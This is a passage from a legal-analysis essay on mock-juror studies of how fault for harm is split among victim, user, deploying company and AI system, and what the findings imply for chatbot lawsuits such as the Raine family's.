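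Another study added the system's developer, which had either released the system after its tests revealed the danger or never run the tests. Participants saw the developer as an important cause in both versions, with no significant difference. In court, a claimant would find it harder to connect the missing tests to the harm. Mentioning the developer also reduced the blame and causal responsibility that participants assigned to the user, but had little effect on their view of the AI.

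These studies concern theft, and people may judge suicide quite differently. Participants also read descriptions of exactly what each party had done, whereas jurors have to work that out from disputed evidence. For the counterfactual question, participants imagined each party's contribution removed entirely. A claim about a fixed model instead requires imagining a more careful version of the same AI.

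Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people reassign the blame they place on an AI system when the law does not let it bear fault. They gave each of 199 American mock jurors two of four invented cases, involving a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first learned simple versions of the tests for lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeability. They then divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

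Of the 190 participants who passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. They did so more often when the company had contributed to the harm. The AI was blamed in about 40% of answers in the manuscript case and 37% in the data case, where the company had contributed, compared with 16% in the kidnapping case and 10% in the weight-loss case, where it had not.

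When participants could no longer blame the AI, many of them did not transfer its whole share to the company. Three people had divided the fault in the manuscript case identically, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Their second answers were very different:

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Victim's compensation for a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
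| Company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Victim and user take more | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The last column assumes that the court reduces the damages by the victim's share of the fault and that the victim can collect the rest.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim or the user ended up with a noticeably larger share of the blame. Some of this is arithmetic, because keeping the remaining shares in proportion means increasing all of them. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Neither percentage measures how much blame moved.

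The effect could be worse for claimants in the chatbot suits than in the experiment, where the victim and the user were different people. Adam Raine, Mathias Habib and Scott Winters were each both the victim and the user. Shifting blame from the chatbot to either the victim or the user would therefore reduce the same family's compensation, and OpenAI already attributes part of the harm to Adam.

The researchers also taught some participants rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on the award. Under contributory negligence, for example, a victim with any fault receives nothing. An on-screen calculator showed participants how their findings would affect the award. Participants rarely moved a party's share of fault across a threshold set by one of these rules, and those who did gave new reasons about the facts without mentioning the rule or the money. Lawyers may therefore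 learn little from jurors' explanations of why they changed a finding of fault.

The experiment did not test how jurors react to evidence about randomness, but it suggests a risk for claimants. If a developer tells the jury that the sampler drew a bad reply by chance, some jurors may think of the model as a culprit separate from the company, and then have to place the model's share of the blame elsewhere. The Raines describe the replies as design choices, which keeps attention on the people who made those choices. With that argument, the family must also show that a different design would have changed what happened to Adam.
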